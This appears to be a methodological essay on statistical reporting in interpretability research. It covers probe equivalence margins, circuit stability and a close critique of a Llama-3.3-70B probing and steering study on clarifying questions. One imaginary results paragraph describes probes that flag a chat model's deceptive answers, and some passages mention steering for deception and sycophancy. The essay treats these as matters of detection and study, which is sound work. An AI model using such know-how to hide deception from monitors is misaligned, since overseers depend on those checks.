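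Both changes, 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma, are smaller than the 0.05 margin. Pandey argues for equivalence by comparing these point estimates with the margin and noting that the separate intervals overlap, but this isn't enough to establish it. For equivalence in Gemma, the standard error of the difference would have to be below (0.05 − 0.026)/1.645, or about 0.015. With the 100 test statements per class that he describes, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.038, so the errors before and after training would need a correlation above about 0.93. A correlation that high is possible because the test statements are the same, but it needs checking. In Mistral, a correlation of about 0.6 would be enough, so the claim is much safer there.

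The margin also has to suit the size of the signal. Gemma's probe began only 0.174 above chance, so a loss of 0.05 would remove 29% of its advantage. A researcher who considers a loss of that size important needs a narrower margin and more examples.

Showing equivalence can require a large study even when there is no true difference. If two probes both have an AUROC of 0.75, testing equivalence within a margin of 0.05 at 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference. The test needs about 160 examples per class if both probes use the same examples and their errors correlate at 0.8. With separate test sets, it needs about 810 per class for each probe.

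### When the explanation varies between samples

The explanation may also be uncertain, such as which layer or components carry a signal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this uncertainty for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The methods they studied estimate how much each connection in a model affects its output, average these estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the most important connections.

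The researchers took 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on each, for three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. The index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that overlap would share about 14. Circuits were more stable when the prompts were paraphrased or replaced with new ones of the same kind, with an average index of about 0.8. New prompts also bring sampling noise, so some of the extra instability under bootstrapping may have come from the repeated prompts in each sample.

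The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. For a task about comparing years, two reasonable configurations of one method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, with only three in common. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs. A researcher who ran only one configuration could not have told from this error rate that a mostly different circuit did about as well.

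Part of the instability comes from the models. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their study covers models of up to about one billion parameters and a single family of methods, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

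Researchers can run the same check in a probing study with little extra computation, because each bootstrap refit already selects a layer and a direction. They can report how often each layer came out best, and the average cosine similarity between refitted probes at one layer. This average is 1 if the probes all point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated.

### A model paragraph and a reporting list

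The results of an imaginary study could read as follows:

> The test set contained 100 scenarios, each with one deceptive and one honest answer from the same eight-billion-parameter chat model. The layer, penalty and thresholds were chosen by cross-validation on 200 other scenarios, and the test set was used once. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.87), compared with 0.74 (0.67 to 0.81) for a classifier trained on the text of the same scenarios. The difference was 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13), with the interval computed from 2,000 resamples of whole scenarios, keeping both methods fixed. When the probe was refitted on resampled training scenarios, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.02. At thresholds intended to give 5% false alarms, the probe flagged 34 of the 100 deceptive answers and 6 of the 100 honest ones, while the text classifier flagged 23 and 5. On 60 scenarios from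 another team, the difference in AUROC was 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12). The results support a small advantage over the text classifier on new scenarios of the original kind in this model. Whether the advantage extends to scenarios from other sources remains uncertain, and the study tested no other model.

A reader can check a results section against six items:

- Unit: what counts as one independent case, and which examples belong to the same case.
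- Number at each level: examples per class, scenarios, datasets and models, for training and testing separately.
- Selection: every layer, token position, penalty and signal that the researcher tried, and the data used to choose among them.
- Baseline: the strongest alternative explanation or existing method, with the same training data as the probe.
- Interval: an interval for the gain, the method behind it, what it resamples, and whether the probe stays fixed.
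- Scope: the sources and exact model versions to which the claim applies, including any on which the probe failed.

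## One small study examined from start to finish

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had to make most of the decisions described so far in one small experiment. He first sent the same prompts to six chat models from different developers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied to 42 of 100 prompts with a clarifying question and did what the prompt asked for nearly all of the other 58. He then tested whether a probe could use the model's activations to predict which it would do, before it had written anything. Finally, he altered the activations to see whether the behaviour changed.

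### The prompts and the labels

The prompts ask for help in everyday situations, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died. For the comparison of models, each prompt also had a second version with added pressure, such as an instruction to be excessively cheerful. The probing experiment uses only the plain versions. All six models judged every response, and the judging prompt did not name the model that wrote the response. Each Llama response has the label that the five models other than Llama chose most often.

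The label for clarifying questions, "derail", also covers off-task and unclear responses, so the 42 may include a few that aren't questions. The judges agreed less on plain prompts (Fleiss' kappa of 0.533) than on pressured ones (0.893). Jalal-Kamali writes that every claim in the paper comes from pressured prompts, but this overlooks the probing experiment.

Other evidence supports the labels. He generated new responses to 50 of the prompts on a separate copy of the model, without random sampling, and 48 received the same label as before. More labels would have changed if Llama often switched between asking and answering on the same prompt, so one response per prompt was enough.

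### The probe's score

Jalal-Kamali saved the activation at the last prompt token in every fourth layer, giving 8,192 numbers at each of 20 layers. He trained a logistic regression at each layer and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, with a nested inner loop to choose the penalty. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20. It stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, peaking at 0.866.

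The paper gives no interval for the peak. The simple formula gives a standard error of ½ × √(0.116/42 + 0.116/58), or 0.035, so the 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.93, about 0.07 either way. This interval leaves out the variation from training on these particular prompts. Widening it 1.6 times, as Bates and colleagues found necessary in a similar case, would make it about 0.11 either way.

The simple interval also doesn't account for choosing the best of 20 layers, but that matters less. Eleven consecutive layers scored between 0.83 and 0.87, so a typical score of about 0.85 describes the result fairly without any selection. Possible leakage between folds is harder to assess. The folds balanced the two classes but didn't keep similar prompts together, so the score is somewhat too high if several prompts describe nearly the same situation. The prompts are public, so another researcher could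 group them by situation and repeat the analysis.

To test whether chance could explain the scores, he shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onwards, the real score was better than all 200 shuffled ones. He correctly reports this as p ≈ 0.005, since 1/201 is the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers requires 0.0025, so no layer can pass. The 16 layers from layer 16 onwards all pass the Benjamini-Hochberg method, because its cut-off for the sixteenth-smallest p-value is 16 × 0.05/20 = 0.04.

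The result fails the Bonferroni correction because there were too few shuffles, not because the evidence is weak. The peak is 0.366 above chance. If there were no signal, balanced accuracy on these prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, or somewhat more under cross-validation. With 399 shuffles, the p-value could have been as low as 0.0025.

### A smaller model as the baseline

A request to comfort a friend leaves out most of what a writer would want to know, so a probe could score well by recognising vague prompts without detecting anything about Llama's upcoming response. To measure how much of the score could come from the prompt alone, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it processed the same prompts. This small model had written none of the responses, so its activations could predict them only from information in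 the prompt. The control needs no new labels and can pick up aspects of meaning that a word count would miss.

The small model's probe reached 0.72, which is 0.146 below the large model's peak. If the two scores were independent, the gap would have a standard error of √(0.035² + 0.045²), or 0.057, and an interval from about 0.03 to 0.26. But both probes classified the same prompts, so the correct interval comes from the paired results. If their errors correlate at 0.3, for example, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.24. The large model's advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

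The advantage may also come from better reading, since an ideal reader of the prompt could do at least as well as any probe on Llama's activations. A one-billion-parameter model is far from an ideal reader, and Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of the gap may arise because the larger model represents the prompt in more detail. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and the probes were right 91 to 97% of the time. Those probes had 800 training questions, and differences in wording may have helped them, so the figures aren't comparable with 0.72. But they make it plausible that a larger model would find more in Jalal-Kamali's prompts than the 1B model did.

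A fairer baseline would be another developer's model of about the same size. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Probes on another model's activations did as well as probes on the model's own on mathematics, and did as well on factual questions for two of the three models.

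However, models tend to succeed on the same questions, so one model's activations may predict another's success just by reflecting the first model's own success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. In this subset, a model's own activations had a small advantage over the other model's on factual questions and none on mathematics. Even that advantage may be partly artificial, because the two models' results are always opposite on these questions, so a probe that detects the other model's own success will tend to predict wrongly.

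Four of the other five models in Jalal-Kamali's study asked for clarification on at most five of the 100 prompts, so the prompts don't force every model to ask. But Llama might ask at a lower level of vagueness than those four do. In that case, a good measure of vagueness would still predict which prompts lead Llama to ask.

Simple text baselines would also help. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used probes to predict whether a model was about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly, and compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question. The probe's advantage was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. The size of the advantage in one model is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

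### Steering and ablation

An intervention usefully complements a small probing study because the researcher alters the model's activations while keeping each prompt the same. The prompt's length and vagueness therefore can't explain a change in the response.

Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means at layer 40, halfway through the network, using 50 of the prompts. He then added multiples of this direction at every token while the model responded to the other 50. Activations at that layer have a median length of 12.1, so the largest vector he added was about as long as a typical activation.

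| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Derail" responses, of 50 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 43 |

At −12, none of the 20 prompts that had originally led to questions still did so. At +12, 23 more prompts led to questions, and none of the original 20 stopped doing so. The highest rate was 86%, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 93%. The text reportedly stayed fluent and on task at both extremes.

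The sweep has no random direction as a control, and a push this large can change behaviour whichever way it points. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of one behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. Effects of that size couldn't explain a rise of 46 points in one direction and a fall of 40 in the other, so the missing control is a minor weakness here.

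A direction might also control only the first few words. Kazei made nearly every response from Qwen3-1.7B open like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations produced the same share of refusals. In Jalal-Kamali's study, the judges labelled whole responses, and the clarification requests at +12 contained several questions, so the effect went beyond the opening. But starting the response with the first words of a question might have had the same effect, and he didn't test this.

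For the ablation, he removed the direction from the activations at all 80 layers. He fitted the direction on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves, so he never tested a direction on a prompt he had used to fit it.

| "Derail" responses, of 50 | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

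Across both halves, the ablation reduced the number of prompts that produced the behaviour from 44 to 14 out of 100. It stopped the behaviour on 32 prompts and started it on two. The reduction is 30 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 40. Jalal-Kamali's conclusion that the direction accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour is about right.

Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 responses in one half and 44 in the other, but changed hardly any labels. The wording changes are a good check that the control had an effect. He describes the random direction as having equal norm, but this doesn't make the two ablations equally strong. An ablation's strength depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction, not on the length of the vector that defines it. In 8,192 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about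 1/√8,192, or 1.1%, of the activation's length. Its component along the fitted direction may be much larger.

*SteerCheck* (2026) likewise notes that an ordinary random direction matches the fitted direction only in scale. Better controls match it more closely, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two. The first, a random direction with the same covariance as the activations, tests whether any typical direction would have the effect. The second, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

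Jalal-Kamali could have shuffled the labels of the 50 training prompts, recalculated the difference of means and ablated the resulting direction. He would have needed at least 19 such directions to reach a p-value of 0.05, but he used only one random direction in each half. His result would probably hold up under this test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) drew 20 directions for each type of control, and even those fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect on average.

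Neither intervention shows what the direction represents. It could represent "this prompt is vague" or "ask now", and adding either signal could lead the model to ask a question. Models can recognise ambiguity without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models and found that most recognised 60 to 80% of ambiguous questions when told to judge them, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given the ambiguous questions to answer, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. To test what the direction represents, a researcher could steer Llama and then have it judge whether the prompt is ambiguous. If the judgements changed along with the behaviour, the direction would probably represent perceived ambiguity. If only the behaviour changed, the direction would be closer to a decision to ask.

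### How stable the direction is

Fitting the direction separately on each half of the prompts also shows how much it depends on the sample. The two differences of means had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which is an angle of 35°. Unrelated directions in 8,192 dimensions would have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

This *split-half* cosine, $c$, also gives an estimate of how close each direction is to the one that unlimited prompts of the same kind would produce. If each half yields that ideal direction plus independent noise, its cosine with the ideal is $\sqrt{c}$, here 0.91. For a direction fitted on all 100 prompts, the noise is smaller and the cosine is

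$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.64}{1.82}} = 0.95$$

So although 100 prompts leave the probe's accuracy uncertain by 7 points or more, they locate the difference of means quite precisely.

Jalal-Kamali also fitted a direction with ridge regression, and its split-half cosine was only 0.29, or 73°. The two methods still separated the held-out prompts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge and 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of means, each with a standard error of around 0.04. With so many features, very different directions can separate the same prompts, and ridge regression can use faint patterns that appear in only one half. A stronger penalty would bring its direction closer to the difference of means, so the 0.29 applies only to the penalty he used.

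He concludes that the difference of means is the more reliable estimate at this sample size. It is more stable, but he didn't steer with the ridge direction, which might have worked equally well. Kazei found three directions between 50° and 81° apart, and each turned most wrong answers into openings of refusals. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, likewise found that different types of training prompt gave distinct directions that steered about equally well. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, the difference of means steered better for deception and high-stakes situations, but logistic regression steered better for sycophancy.

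A stable direction can still represent the wrong property. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) fitted directions for emotions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. Two anger directions fitted on different halves of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65, but an anger direction from one half and a surprise direction from the other had a cosine of 0.60. A split-half cosine therefore needs to be compared with the cosines between directions for different properties. In Jalal-Kamali's study, an obvious direction to compare is the one that separates short prompts from long ones. If it were almost as close to the asking direction as the asking directions from the two halves are to each other, the stable signal could mostly reflect length.

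### What the study supports, and what to add

For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and prompts of this kind, the study gives strong evidence that one direction affects whether the model asks a clarifying question. It also gives good evidence that a probe can predict this before the response begins. It gives weaker evidence that the probe detects more than a careful reading of the prompt would reveal.

The study doesn't show whether the direction works on other requests, such as factual questions or programming tasks, or whether other models have a similar direction. Of the five other models, Claude Opus 4.7 asked on 60 prompts, but its weights are closed. The remaining four asked too rarely on these prompts to train a probe, so a replication would need an open model that asks more often, or prompts that lead more models to ask.

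Other studies have found related signals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that affects whether models such as Qwen3-4B abstain, and Zhang and colleagues steered a small number of neurons to move models from answering towards abstaining. But their definition of abstention includes refusals as well as clarifying questions, so the behaviour isn't quite the same.

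The most useful addition would be about 200 new prompts from other writers, with Llama asking on roughly half. Jalal-Kamali could fix the layer, probe and direction in advance and use the new prompts only for testing. A balanced accuracy of 0.85 would then have an interval of about 0.05 either way, without the extra uncertainty of cross-validation. The same prompts could test the ablation and show whether either result depends on habits of phrasing in the original set. A pilot should first estimate how often Llama asks, because at a rate of 5%, finding 100 positive examples would take about 2,000 prompts.

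Running another 70-billion-parameter model on the existing prompts would take less work than adding new prompts, since it needs no new labels. But it would only improve the baseline for the probe, while new prompts would test both the probe and the interventions.
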